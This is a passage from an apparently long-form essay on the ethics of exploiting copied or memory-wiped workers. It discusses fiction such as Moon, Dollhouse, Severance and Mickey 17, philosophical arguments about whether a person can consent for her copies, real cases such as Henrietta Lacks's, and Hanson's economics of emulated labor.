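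A reader of that summary raised an objection that applies especially well to emulations. Slowing down a processor lengthens the pauses between steps without slowing its signals, and a pause in which nothing is computed seems no more important than dreamless sleep. In the first run of the scan in "Lena", the copy's seven and a quarter minutes of discomfort take nearly an hour and a half outside. If the extra time consists of pauses, his discomfort is no worse than it would have been at normal speed. That is much easier to believe than that it is twelve times as bad, which would follow if clock time were what counts. By the same reasoning, Matt's fast computer removes only the pauses, so the copy still lives through all six months.

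Mogensen's view wouldn't excuse Matt even if it were right. It concerns how a pain's length adds to its badness, and he allows that changing mental speed can cause other harms. Greta's copy comes out of the white room broken, and she then spends years running the house at normal speed, where subjective time and clock time match.

### Time served for other reasons

Other writers have used long subjective time mainly as a punishment. Horrified Magazine describes the convict's copy in "Black Museum", whom visitors can electrocute repeatedly, but nobody wants any work from him. In "Hard Time", a 1996 episode of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, an alien court convicts the engineer Miles O'Brien of espionage and, in a few hours, gives him the memory of twenty years in a cell. Back home, he hoards food, sleeps on the floor and comes close to killing himself. O'Brien is not a copy, and the aliens gain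 only what they save on prisons.

It is unclear whether O'Brien lives through the twenty years at high speed or simply wakes up remembering them. In a similar case from Mogensen, a minute of pain with a false memory of five earlier minutes is clearly less bad than six minutes of pain. The effect on O'Brien afterward would be the same either way, and so would the effect on Greta's copy. If Matt could write memories directly, he could give her memories of the six months without running them, which would avoid 4,900 hours of computation.

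## Workers with erased memories in film and television

The aliens in "Hard Time" put false memories into a living man. In several films and series, an employer does the same to its workers or erases their memories. These workers have bodies that need food and sleep, so the employer can't run them at a thousand times normal speed and instead relies on controlling what they remember.

### Three years on the far side of the Moon

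In Duncan Jones's film *Moon* (2009), Sam Bell works alone at a station that mines helium-3, a fuel, for Lunar Industries. He has two weeks left on a three-year contract. He believes live communication with Earth has broken down. His only company is GERTY, the station's AI, and recorded messages from his wife, Tess, who was pregnant when he left. He starts to hallucinate, crashes his rover and passes out.

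Sam wakes up in the infirmary with no memory of the crash. He overhears GERTY talking live to the managers on Earth, which should be impossible, and tricks it into letting him outside. In the wrecked rover he finds another Sam Bell, barely alive. Both men are clones with the original Sam's memories. GERTY woke the new one after the crash and convinced him that his three years were just beginning.

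Earlier clones all fell ill as their contracts ran out. Each lay down in a pod, expecting to sleep through the trip home, and the pod incinerated him. Hundreds more clones are stored in a hidden vault. The company jams the live signal, but the older Sam drives out of the jammer's range and calls home. His fifteen-year-old daughter, Eve, answers and tells him that Tess died years ago, and he hears the original Sam's voice in the background.

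Eve's age suggests that the station has been through about five contracts. At three years each, even two hundred clones would last another six hundred years. Context drift makes MMAcevedo less useful in "Lena", but it hardly matters here, because the work stays the same and the jammer blocks news of other changes. The contract length also suits the company because Sam expects to go home at about the time his body fails, so no clone lives long enough to ask why he is still there.

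The scheme breaks down because two Sams are awake at once. The older one knows the station but is dying, and the newer one is healthy but has only just woken up. They fight before they cooperate. The newer Sam then plans to treat a clone much as the company would, by waking a third one and leaving him to die in the rover so that the older Sam can escape. The older Sam goes back to the rover himself instead. Before the newer one leaves for Earth, he wipes GERTY's record of what happened, this time using a reset against the company. He also sends a harvester to wreck the jamming antenna so the next clone can call home.

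### Five years as a doll

Joss Whedon's series *Dollhouse* (2009–2010) is about a secret business run by the Rossum Corporation. Its staff copy volunteers' minds into storage and wipe their brains, leaving them childlike and easily led. When a client pays for an "engagement", a programmer imprints one of these "dolls" with an invented personality that has suitable skills and memories, such as a hostage negotiator or a bride for an arms dealer, and wipes the doll again afterwards. Volunteers sign up for five years, after which they are supposed to get their own minds back and receive a lot of money. They are not supposed to remember the work.

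Some of the dolls do not join freely. Caroline Farrell, who becomes Echo, signs because Rossum has caught her after a break-in at one of its laboratories. Priya never agrees. A rich man she rejected drugs her until she seems insane, and she ends up in the Dollhouse as Sierra.

The original woman loses five years of her life, while the invented people imprinted on her are erased at the end of each job. They work willingly because the programmer gives them the desires the job requires. Dr. Saunders, the house's physician, discovers that she is one of these imprints. She could try to recover the woman whose body she has, but she doesn't want to because she would cease to exist.

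Echo remembers things that the wipes should have erased. She scratches notes inside the lid of her sleeping pod, where she will see them after the next wipe, and eventually develops a self with the skills of all her imprints. In the first season's last regular episode, she meets Caroline, whose stored mind has been loaded into another woman's body. Caroline says that she signed a contract, and Echo answers that nobody can sign a contract to be a slave.

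### Mickey's many deaths and Colter's eight minutes

In Bong Joon Ho's film *Mickey 17* (2025), Mickey Barnes joins a space expedition to colonize an ice planet to escape a loan shark. He signs up as an "Expendable" without reading the form. Whenever he dies, a machine prints another body and loads his saved memories into it. Scientists let the planet's viruses kill one Mickey after another until they have a vaccine.

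In the film *Mickey 17*, Mickey knows he is a copy. He stays in the job because he owes money to a murderer at home and can't leave the spaceship. The other people on board soon take his deaths for granted. When the seventeenth Mickey falls into a crevasse, his friend Timo retrieves the flamethrower and leaves him there.

Mickey 17 survives, gets back to the ship, and finds Mickey 18 already printed. Kenneth Marshall, the politician in charge, has sworn to destroy all copies of anyone who exists twice. Mickey 18, who is much more aggressive, tries to kill Mickey 17. They then consider taking turns working and dying. It is odd that they differ so much, since they come from the same saved memories, but Mickey 18's defiance is useful to the plot.

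Marshall's final mistake is to destroy the memory backups. Without them, neither Mickey can expect to be printed again, so both now have good reason to fear a bomb, and Marshall can control them with explosive vests. But he also now depends on two men who have no backups to return to. Mickey 18 blows up both himself and Marshall, and Mickey 17 later blows up the printer.

Jones returned to the subject in *Source Code* (2011), a partial exception because its worker has to keep his memories. Colter Stevens, an army pilot, repeatedly enters a re-creation of the last eight minutes before a bomb destroys a train, and has to work out who planted it. The train resets each time, but Colter remembers every attempt. He believes he is sitting in a capsule, but the remains of his body are on life support. He asks to die once he has finished, and the program's director agrees. The director then orders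 an officer to wipe Colter's memory and keep him for the next attack, but she switches off his life support instead.

### A worker who never leaves the office

Dan Erickson had the idea for *Severance* while working in the office of a door factory, where he wished he could skip the eight-hour workday. "White Christmas" was another influence. In the series, which began in 2022, a company called Lumon Industries uses a brain chip to divide an employee's memories in two, so that her "innie" remembers only work and her "outie" remembers only life outside it. The innie steps into the elevator in the evening and, from her perspective, immediately steps out the next morning. She never experiences a night, a meal at home or a weekend.

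Unlike a worker who is reset, an innie remembers all her time on the job. Her outie feeds, houses and rests the body they share. A menial worker in "Lena" spends two thirds of his subjective time resting, while an innie spends nearly all of hers at work and still arrives rested if her outie has slept.

Innies remember their grievances too, so Lumon offers them rewards such as finger traps, caricatures and, for the best worker of the quarter, a "waffle party" with masked dancers. It punishes them in the break room, where a supervisor makes Helly, a new employee, repeat an apology more than a thousand times until he thinks she means it. The managers also encourage departments to distrust each other, and they treat the company's founder almost as a god.

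Helly wants to leave from the moment she wakes up on a conference table. When her outie denies her request to resign, Helly threatens to injure herself with a paper cutter unless the managers let her record a video. She has leverage that Greta's copy in "White Christmas" lacks, because she can damage the body she shares with her outie. The outie sends back a recording in which she refuses again and denies that Helly is a person. Helly hangs herself in the elevator, where she switches between innie and outie. She survives, and three days later the outie sends her back to work.

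Helly's outie is Helena Eagan, the daughter of Lumon's chief executive, who had the procedure as a publicity stunt. The other outies have more ordinary reasons. Mark Scout, who leads Helly's team, is grieving for his wife, and the procedure gives him several hours a day when he doesn't know she ever existed. The critic at TV Obsessive argues that Mark, who signed up freely, is exploiting himself.

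In *To Thine Own Selves Be True*, the philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon explains the conflict as what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party makes decisions on behalf of another but has different interests, like a banker who profits from giving a client bad advice. An outie decides where the innie will work and whether the innie may stop, and receives the wages for work that only the innie experiences. The memory barrier also protects the outie from guilt, because he can sincerely think of himself as decent when he can't reach the memories that contain all the evidence against him.

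Licon thinks an outie has two reasons to behave better. An innie who feels exploited may sabotage the work, and two people with one brain and much the same temperament should find it unusually easy to imagine being in each other's place. The second reason seems too hopeful to me. Helena has seen Helly's video and knows about the hanging, so she knows enough to imagine how Helly feels, but she doesn't think Helly's feelings count.

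In the second season (2025), Dylan, another member of the team, kisses his outie's wife, who has been visiting him at work. When she ends the visits, he asks to resign, but his outie refuses. The philosopher Bertha Alvarez Manninen, in *Two Persons in One Man* (Blog of the APA, 2025), attributes the refusal largely to the kiss. Paweł Rzewuski, in *Severance* (Church Life Journal), suggests that the outie feels like a failure and is taking revenge, though possibly on himself.

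At the end of that season, Mark's two selves finally talk to each other by taking turns in front of a video camera. The outie has learned that his wife, Gemma, is alive and that Lumon is holding her. He asks the innie to rescue her and hopes the two selves can then merge their memories. The innie has fallen in love with Helly and suspects a merger would leave very little of him. He gets Gemma to the exit but stays inside with Helly.

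Apple bought *Severance* from its production studio in February 2026 and expects it to run for four seasons. Filming of the third season began in July, according to Allard's *Le tournage de la saison 3 de Severance est lancé* (2026). At the end of that month, Begeek's *Severance saison 3* (2026) reported that there was no release date. Adam Scott, who plays Mark, confirmed in August that the cast was at work, according to SuperHeroHype's *Adam Scott Has Amazing News for Severance Fans After That Long Wait* (2026).

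### What keeps them working

| Means of compliance | *Moon* | *Dollhouse* | *Severance* | *Mickey 17* | *Source Code* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memories | The original Sam's marriage and training | A whole invented life for each job | None, but most of a life is missing | None | None |
| Promised end date | Three years | Five years, for the original | None that the innie would survive | None | The end of the mission |
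| Ignorance of alternatives | A jammed signal | Dolls don't know what they are | No knowledge of the outside | None | He doesn't know the state of his body |
| Rewards | Messages from home | Money, for the original | Finger traps, waffle parties | An escape from his creditor | Permission to die |
| Threats | None while he believes the story | Prison, for Caroline | The break room | Death without a reprint | More deaths on the train |
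| Isolation from other copies | The rest are asleep in a vault | The original is in storage | Detectors stop written messages | Duplicates are illegal | He has no copies |

An employer who can give workers false beliefs has less need to threaten them. Sam Bell works conscientiously for three years because he thinks he is an ordinary employee. Mickey knows almost everything, so his employers depend on his debts and on force. Innies know more than Sam but less than Mickey. They know that they are severed and that another self exists, but they know only what their managers tell them about that self's life.

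Nearly all these employers also keep the copies apart, and in most of the stories the trouble begins when they fail to. In *Moon*, Sam Bell, alone on the base, can explain a strange noise or an overheard conversation as illness, but not a second Sam Bell. The copies don't get along when they meet, at least at first. The Sams fight, Mickey 18 tries to commit murder, and Mark's innie walks out on the conversation with his outie.

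Innies can't meet their outies, so they depend on evidence that others leave them. A former colleague, Petey, has hidden a hand-drawn map of Lumon's corridors for Mark. Mark's outie later carries a dead security chief's key card to work, where his innie finds it and can open the doors. The team uses the card to reach a control room, where Dylan wakes the others' innies outside the office. Helly then tells a crowd at a company gala how Lumon treats innies.

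The shared body may also carry some information between innie and outie. Irving, the oldest of the team, sees black liquid spreading over his desk at work, while his outie spends his nights repeatedly painting the same dark corridor in the building. Mark and his sister try to burn a message into his retinas as an afterimage for his innie to see, but a former Lumon surgeon tells them it won't work. The method relies on a shared body, so it would be no use to a copy made of software.

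### Is it just a job?

Many critics think *Severance* is about work as it already exists. Post45's *Unsevered Is Not a Word* (2024) calls it one of the most uncompromising anti-work shows on television. Emily Herring writes in *The secret at the heart of Severance* that the technology raises relevant questions about exploitation under capitalism, as well as old ones about the self. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Please try to enjoy each fact equally* (2026), the show now seems less like speculative fiction than a portrait of contemporary life.

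Madsen and Madsen (2025), in *The TV Series Severance as Speculative Organizational Critique*, make the most detailed case. They watched the first season several times and compared Lumon's methods with those that management researchers have studied, including constant surveillance, childish prizes and demands that workers display the right emotions. They argue that the chip exaggerates a familiar problem, in which a worker technically agrees to something but has no real power to refuse. They add that exaggeration can hide the ambiguities of real workplaces.

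Much in these stories supports reading the technology as only a device. In *Severance*, Lumon could use the break room and the finger traps on employees with intact memories. *Mickey 17* is even closer to real life, since people already take dangerous jobs far from home to pay their debts. *Moon* is about a company that doesn't want to pay to train and transport new staff. If this reading is right, the remedies should be ordinary too, such as honest contracts, decent managers and a right to quit.

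In *Severance*, however, those remedies wouldn't be enough. In *Severed Minds*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Jeremy Davis argues that the procedure creates a new person who never agreed to it, has no control over her life and works entirely for someone else's benefit. He calls an innie "a kind of slave" to the outie. Lumon's culture makes matters worse, but he thinks severance would be wrong at any company.

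If Lumon closed the break room, shortened the hours and served excellent food, an ordinary employee would have little left to complain about, because she could go home and spend her wages. An innie would still never go outdoors, and her outie would still spend the money. Even a right to quit would not help her much, because she would stop existing if she used it. At the start of the second season, Lumon offers the four members of the team the chance to leave for good, and all of them stay. Their choice may show only that they don't want to die, whereas in a normal office it would be evidence that the job is tolerable. When Lumon later fires Irving, Dylan insists on holding a funeral.

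This argument seems to depend on counting the innie and the outie as two people. Manninen contrasts two theories of whether they are. John Locke held that a person continues as far back as her consciousness and memory reach, so two sets of memories in one body make two persons. Animalism, which the philosopher Eric Olson defends, holds that a person is a living organism, and Mark is only one organism. Mark says early on that there is no other person and that he does the job. The Prindle Institute (2022) describes the usual defense of severance as the claim that people should be free to make choices that affect only themselves. This defense is stronger if Mark is right, because his choice to take a dull job and forget it then affects only him.

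I don't think the animalist answer removes the problem. Even if Helly and Helena are one person, somebody is miserable now and asking to stop, and the refusal comes from a state of mind in which she will never remember the misery. Manninen compares such conflicts to those over living wills. A healthy person may ask her doctors to stop feeding her if she develops advanced dementia, but then want to eat when the time comes. The comparison is useful, but a person with advanced dementia can't go back to being the one who signed the form. Helena returns every evening and could cancel the arrangement the next day, which makes her refusal harder to excuse.

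The series also includes severed people who have no job. A politician's wife appears to have had a baby at a lodge whose cabins can switch guests to an innie for the birth. Synapsis' *Severing the Academic Mind* (2025) counts this among the show's more sinister turns. Lumon has split Gemma's mind into many parts and gives each one a single unpleasant experience, such as a visit to the dentist. Management reform would not help these innies, because their lives consist only of experiences someone else wanted to avoid.

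Licon allows that severance could sometimes be acceptable. Burt, a retired colleague of Irving's, had the procedure for religious reasons, hoping his innie would be innocent of his sins. An intelligence officer might choose it so that nobody could force secrets out of her, and both of her selves might approve on reflection. These exceptions require the innie to have some say. The woman in the birthing cabin has no chance to give her opinion, because she wakes up in labor and her outie returns once the baby is born.

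## Whether a person can consent on behalf of their copies

Suppose a company offers Ines, a translator, $100,000 to let it scan her brain and run one copy of her, which will translate manuals for five years. The scan won't hurt her. She reads the whole contract, asks sensible questions and signs. The copy wakes up, learns that she is the copy, and refuses to work.

The company has Ines's signature, and her copy remembers signing. Few owners of copies in these stories have such strong evidence of consent. Nanette Cole didn't know about her copy, and Joan Tait only clicked to accept some terms of service. If Ines's consent can't oblige her copy to work, the copies of Cole and Tait certainly aren't obliged to.

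### Before the scan, a second after it, and a year later

Before the scan only Ines exists, so only her consent can count. She can agree to the risks of the procedure and to strangers having access to her memories. In a discussion of whom to emulate first, *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes that candidates live with the research team for as long as the project can afford, so that anyone with doubts can back out. A donor who regrets the scan afterward may find that ethical rules forbid switching the emulation off. The paper also suggests asking the donor's family for consent, because the donor's memories contain their secrets too.

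One second after Ines is scanned, she and her copy have the same memories and values. The copy's character has had no time to change, so that can't explain her refusal. She has learned only that she will do the work while the other Ines keeps the money. Ines signed thinking of herself as the one who gets paid. If she had expected to be the one translating manuals, she would probably have refused on Monday.

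After a year the two women differ. The copy may like the work, and Ines may regret the arrangement. Suppose Ines withdraws her consent and asks the company to delete the copy, as Acevedo wants for all his copies in "Lena", but the copy wants to live. Few people would let Ines have the copy killed on the grounds that Ines signed the contract. But if Ines has no authority over the copy's life, it is hard to see how she could have had the authority to commit the copy to five years of labor.

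The company could answer that a promise, unlike a wish, gives somebody else a claim. That is true, but the company still has to show that its claim is against the copy and not only against Ines.

### The copy who remembers promising

The best argument for holding the copy to the contract is that remembering a promise seems to create some obligation to keep it. If the scanner instead destroyed Ines's brain and the company started a single copy, her bank would expect the copy to pay her mortgage, and the copy would expect to keep the apartment. Most people would find both expectations reasonable.

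In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up remembering his life. He can't be identical to both, since they are two people, and there is no reason he should be one rather than the other. Yet his memories, intentions and character continue in each of them, as they would in ordinary survival. Parfit concluded that this psychological continuity is what matters, not identity. On his view, the copy can't escape the contract just by pointing out that she isn't Ines.

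Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, thinks Parfit may be right on the facts available now, but compares the question to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, a society could reasonably treat whoever acted as a child's father as the father, and no further fact could prove it wrong. Genetics then supplied a fact that many people thought important. A science of consciousness might do the same for copies, perhaps by giving a reason to identify a person with only one successor.

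If the company can hold the copy to Ines's promise because she counts as Ines, then she should also have Ines's rights, including a claim to the $100,000.

The company also couldn't have forced Ines herself to translate. In 1852 an English court forbade the soprano Johanna Wagner to sing for a rival theater, but it accepted that it couldn't make her sing for the one she had signed with. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the United States Supreme Court struck down a law that in practice let the state punish workers for taking an advance and then quitting. Armies can hold people to their service, but an ordinary worker who breaks a contract usually owes money at most. So even if the copy is Ines in every way that matters, the copy can quit just as Ines could.

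John Stuart Mill went further in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should generally leave people's choices about their own lives alone, but he made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery, because the reason for respecting the man's choices is his freedom, and this choice gives up all of it. Mill also doubted that people should be unable to back out of any agreement, except one about money or things worth money. Five years of translating is less than a lifetime of slavery, but the copy can't leave the machine, and the company can start the Monday image again when the five years are over.

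Some philosophers reject Mill's exception. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. But his argument is about people who sell themselves, so it helps the company only if the woman who signed and the woman who has to work are the same person.

### The copy as a new person

If the copy is someone new, Ines's signature looks more like a parent's signature on a labor contract for an unborn child. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that an emulation can't accept or reject its own creation, unlike an airline passenger, who also depends on someone else to stay alive but chose to board the plane. An emulation may be as dependent as a small child for its whole existence, while having an adult's mind. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation has to fulfill a contract it had no part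 in signing, and leave the question open.

The company can reply that it would never have made the copy without the contract, so she owes her existence to it, and a life of translating manuals may be better than none. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case that tests this reply. A couple who don't want children accept $50,000 from a slaveholder to have a child who will be his slave, and they spend the money on a yacht. The child's life is worth living, and without the deal the child would never have existed, so the couple have not made anyone worse off. Yet nearly everybody thinks they have done something terrible.

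The player of the video game *Citizen Sleeper* (2022) is in much the same position as that child, though with an adult's memories. The original sold a copy of their mind to a corporation, Essen-Arp, which put it to work in an artificial body. The copy, called a Sleeper, has escaped to a run-down space station and lives on odd jobs. Essen-Arp designed the body to fall apart without regular doses of a drug called Stabilizer. A runaway who can't get the drug will die, so the corporation hardly needs a valid contract to keep control of its Sleepers. Each day the player rolls dice to spend on tasks, and gets fewer dice as the body's condition worsens.

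Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, which exactly fits the Sleeper's dependence on the drug Stabilizer. One person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski adds that vulnerability comes in degrees and falls as the number of independent suppliers rises. A doctor on the station who can get Stabilizer therefore helps the Sleeper more than a court ruling against Essen-Arp would.

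It can't be wrong merely to create someone who didn't agree to it, since nobody agrees to be born. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a person with good prospects. If the man accepts, he will also get a device that can change that person's moods and intelligence or kill them instantly. It is permissible for him to accept if everyone in his world reliably acts justly, but not if people there are cruel, because the choice depends on how others are likely to use their power over the person. By that standard, Ines might be allowed to have a copy made, but not to hand the copy over to a company that won't let her stop.

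So the copy can quit whether she is Ines or a new person, though if she is Ines she might owe some money. A court could therefore rule on the dispute about translating manuals without first settling the theory of personal identity.

### Consent that has to be renewed

A more modest position is that the copy has to work only while she still agrees to. Zhao and Lin (2026) defend a similar view for patients with brain implants in *Consent in flux*. Patients in a trial often agree before surgery to have the implant removed when the study ends, but some later feel that it is part of them. A woman known as Patient R had a device that predicted her seizures, and when researchers removed it against her wishes, she described losing an irreplaceable part of herself.

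Zhao and Lin distinguish whether the patient's consent was valid when she gave it from whether it still has authority after she has lived with the device. The answers can differ because nobody can know in advance what living with it will be like. They don't think every change of outlook cancels an earlier agreement, since illness and surgery change people too. Their argument depends on the device becoming part of how the patient acts and experiences herself.

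The argument applies even more strongly to the copy. Ines couldn't know what existing as software would be like, and the copy depends on software for her whole body and world from the first second. Zhao and Lin propose asking patients to renew their consent at intervals, and separating a patient's decision to leave a study from her consent to have the implant removed. A copy would similarly need a way to leave the job without being deleted. Otherwise, like the innies in *Severance*, she may keep working just to stay alive.

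Some promises are useful only because a later self can't cancel them. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he ordered while he could hear the Sirens. Psychiatric patients sometimes leave similar instructions for their next episode. Parfit's example is a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and means to give it to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so even if he begs. When he does beg, in middle age, she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it.

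None of these cases helps the company much. Ulysses is tied up for his own good, and he survives. The older nobleman loses his land, but nobody forces him to work it. Ines's copy would have to work for five years to benefit a company and another woman.

Resets are a more serious problem for renewed consent. Suppose the copy works willingly until Friday and then refuses. The company restarts the Monday image, gets another four days of willing work, and repeats this every week. Each copy agrees to the work for as long as she does it. For a refusal to outlast the reset, the company would have to tell each new copy that earlier ones had quit, and why. One copy's refusal need not stop a thousand others from working, since they may feel differently, but they should know about it before they decide.

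### Copies who know the terms

David Brin's novel *Kiln People* (2002) comes closest to a world in which people can reasonably consent for their copies. People there imprint their minds on clay bodies that last about a day and send them out to work or run errands. In the evening, the original can load a copy's memories back into his head. A new copy therefore knows the terms and remembers what earlier days as a copy were like. The copy has a reason to do the job properly, because if he gets home, his day will become part of the original's life. The original has a reason not to give the copy a horrible day, since he may have to remember it.

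The detective Albert Morris makes a cheap green copy to do his chores, and it goes to the beach instead. People call a copy that goes its own way a "frankie", after Frankenstein. Albert's copies are normally very dependable, so his memories of being one gave him little warning. He loses only a day's cleaning. Because a copy lasts for one day, coercing it isn't worth much effort, and this protects it better than any contract would. The arrangement still has a weakness, because an original doesn't have to load a copy's memories of a bad day. If he often declines, he will remember life as a copy as better than it usually is.

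### Why Ines might refuse for her own sake

Ines also has a selfish reason to think about the contract. Before the scan, she may wonder which of the two women she will wake up as. If the chances are equal, she is accepting a 1 in 2 chance of five years of forced labor for $100,000. With N copies, her chance of waking up as the biological woman would be 1 in N + 1. For Acevedo, it would be about 1 in 81, counting only the 80 or so authorized duplicates of his scan.

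The usual reply is that the biological person is certain to walk away. If the company's storage failed and saved nothing, Ines would get up and go home, and writing a file in another room can't change that. The game *SOMA* shows the confusion well. Its hero, Simon, has himself copied into a virtual world aboard a spacecraft and is furious to find that he is still at the bottom of the sea. Catherine tells him that he lost the coin toss, but chance played no part, because the copying was always going to leave that Simon behind and put his copy on the spacecraft.

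The reply rules out the lottery, but Ines might still have a selfish reason to refuse. If Parfit is right, the copy continues Ines's life in the way that matters, so she should care about the copy's future much as she cares about her own. Suppose she can expect forty more good years, and the fee is worth one more to her. The copy's life will be either bad enough to cancel out ten good years or mildly pleasant and worth five.

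| How Ines thinks of the copy | If she refuses | If she agrees and the copy's life is bad | If she agrees and the copy's life is pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else, whose life doesn't affect her interests | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Someone she has an even chance of becoming | 40 | 15.5 | 23 |
| A second future of her own, in addition to the first | 40 | 31 | 46 |

If Ines has an even chance of living either life, she should average their values, as in (41 − 10) / 2 = 15.5, but if she will live both, she should add them, which gives 41 − 10 = 31. On either view, she should refuse if the copy would have a bad life. The views disagree when the copy's life would be pleasant, because that life is a poor exchange if Ines might lose forty good years but a welcome extra if she will have both futures. She should sign without asking how the company will treat the copy only if she regards the copy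 as a stranger.

If the scan destroys the brain, as present methods do, the original person does not live on alongside the emulation. People who hope to survive as emulations therefore have good reason to examine the terms they agree to. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival, mentions the danger that someone with other interests will control the system their mind runs on. It adds that this fear may matter more to people who think the emulation would be them.

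The people most willing to sign the company's contract will often be those who think of a copy as someone else. Their copies will share that opinion and conclude that someone else signed the contract, which is awkward for the company.

### One willing person is enough

A company might try to avoid refusals by copying only people who want to be copied. One respondent to the biostasis survey argued that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, keep expressing enthusiasm. That is true at first, but the emulation could change its mind later, and a person can want to survive as software without wanting to drive a truck. MMAcevedo starts out delighted to take part in research but eventually revolts against menial work.

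Feygin and colleagues would select donors who are benevolent, passive and averse to conflict, because they worry about a powerful emulation turning against humanity. An employer looking for copies who won't complain would choose much the same people. Hiring ten thousand ordinary workers requires terms that ten thousand people will accept, but an employer of copies needs only one suitable person out of eight billion, so that person's agreement is very weak evidence that the terms are fair.

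The agreement may still count for something. Hotels hire people who enjoy talking to strangers, and their contracts are still considered valid. If a copy knows what he is, likes the work, and can stop without being deleted, it is hard to say how anyone has wronged him. Douglas Adams described a more extreme case in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), in which a talking animal, bred to want to be eaten, recommends parts of itself to the diners. Arthur Dent is horrified, and another diner asks whether he would rather eat an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. The scene is disturbing partly because the breeders, who wanted the meat, also produced the animal's wish. A company that only selects Acevedo has interfered less than that, but its operators lie to him about the date and his situation, so he agrees to a job that no longer exists.

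### A photograph, a tumor and a spleen

Three real people lost control of copies of something simpler than a mind. One was Lena Forsén, a Swedish model who posed for the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*. The next year, engineers at the University of Southern California scanned part of the picture as a test image, and it became the standard one in their field. In the mid-1990s, a journal editor received requests to ban the image and encouraged engineers to use others instead. Jeff Seideman, who campaigned to keep it, said in 2016 that after such long use "it's not a person anymore; it's just pixels". A reader quotes his remark in a forum discussion of the essay *Can data die?*.

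Forsén said in early 2019 that she was proud of the picture but wished she had been better paid. Later that year, in the documentary *Losing Lena*, she asked the technology industry to retire it. Some journals had already stopped publishing it, and the IEEE Computer Society, a large professional body, stopped accepting papers that contained it in April 2024. Her case shows that agreeing to one use can lead to thousands of others, and that a person can sometimes end them by persuasion. The picture could not benefit from being retired, as a conscious copy might. Seideman was right that the picture isn't a person, but he overlooked Forsén. Someone who spoke that way about a conscious copy would overlook both the copy and the person it was made from.

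In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumor without her knowledge. She died that year at 31, and her cells became the first human cells to keep dividing indefinitely in laboratories. Her estate sued companies that had made money from them. Michigan Public's *Henrietta Lacks' descendants reach a settlement* (2023) reported the first agreement, with Thermo Fisher Scientific, on August 1, 2023. Novartis settled in February 2026. *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells* (Witte, 2026) reported that the estate had demanded all of Novartis's net profits from the cells. It also reported that the terms of both settlements are secret and that suits against Ultragenyx and Viatris were still active.

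The settlements show that companies will pay to end such a dispute seventy years later, but they resolve no legal question because no court decided who was right. The estate speaks for Lacks and her family, and nobody has to speak for the cells. A copied mind, however, could have interests that conflict with the estate's. An estate might be satisfied with a share of the profits while the copy wanted the work to stop.

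The Supreme Court of California did decide the third case, *John Moore v. The Regents of the University of California*, in 1990. Quimbee's *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* describes Moore as a leukemia patient whose doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. Golde used Moore's cells for research without permission and established a cell line, which the university patented. The court ruled that Moore could sue Golde for not disclosing his research and financial interests. But it refused to treat the cells as Moore's stolen property, partly because that could have made every later researcher who used them liable.

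If a court treated brain scans in the same way, the clinic would have to tell Ines what it planned to do and how it would profit. After that, she would have little ground for complaint, and a later buyer of the file might owe her nothing. The fictional judges who rule against Acevedo in "Lena" leave him with about as little control. But the court in *Moore* had to choose only between a patient and a university. It had no reason to consider whether the cells might object, so the ruling is a poor guide to a case where the copy can testify.

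### Proposals for consent and withdrawal

Anders Sandberg's paper "Ethics of brain emulations" (2014) covers both the donor and the copy. He compares a destructive scan of a living volunteer to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of survival and doubts that the law would soon allow it. Scanning a dead person would be legally easier, but the emulation might then count as the laboratory's property. The publisher's announcement, Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), also lists his questions about ending or reviving emulations and the status of parallel copies.

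As Chomanski reports, Sandberg proposes strict privacy for emulations and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because it is in a sense their body. If Ines's copy owned her hardware, she could refuse to translate without fear that the company would switch her off. Sandberg is less certain about withdrawal. He told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights but be unable to express their wishes, and he asked when people should switch one off or whether they should store it indefinitely. Storage keeps the choice open, but a stored copy can't monitor what the holder of the file does with it.

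Chomanski doubts that laws would be enough, because the officials enforcing them would be as selfish and ill-informed as the people they were supposed to restrain. He suggests that emulations could spend part of their earnings on private protection agencies, or choose their own citizenship, and leave if they were unhappy with the service. He adds that if a scan preserves personal identity, people could hire an agency for their emulated selves before the procedure. Ines could sign such a contract even if the copy turned out to be a different person, because she would be giving the copy a right to leave, which it could decline to use, instead of promising its labor.

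The agency would still have to reach the copy, and the operator controls everything she sees and hears. A copy who believes it is 2033 and the research is going well won't look for a better agency.

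## The economics of labor that can be copied

Suppose Ines's copy wins the right to quit and sets up as a freelance translator. She has to pay for the computer she runs on, and she competes with every other emulated translator, including any new copies of herself. In 1994 Robin Hanson worked out what would happen to the earnings of a worker like her, and most later arguments about emulated workers start from his.

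### How copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The lawyer would keep her job, spouse and paintings, so the copy would have to start from scratch, perhaps with a loan to repay for the copy's hardware. The lawyer agrees as long as she thinks the copy would earn enough to find life worth living.

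The first copy earns a lot, because lawyers charge far more than a computer costs to run. But each copy adds to the supply of legal work and pushes down its price. The lawyer keeps making copies until a new one could expect to earn only the lowest income she would consider worth living on. By then many other lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of her. The others can't prevent this by refusing to copy themselves, since she can supply as many lawyers as the market will take. The argument holds only if each trade has a few people like her, because one alone could limit her copies and keep the price up.

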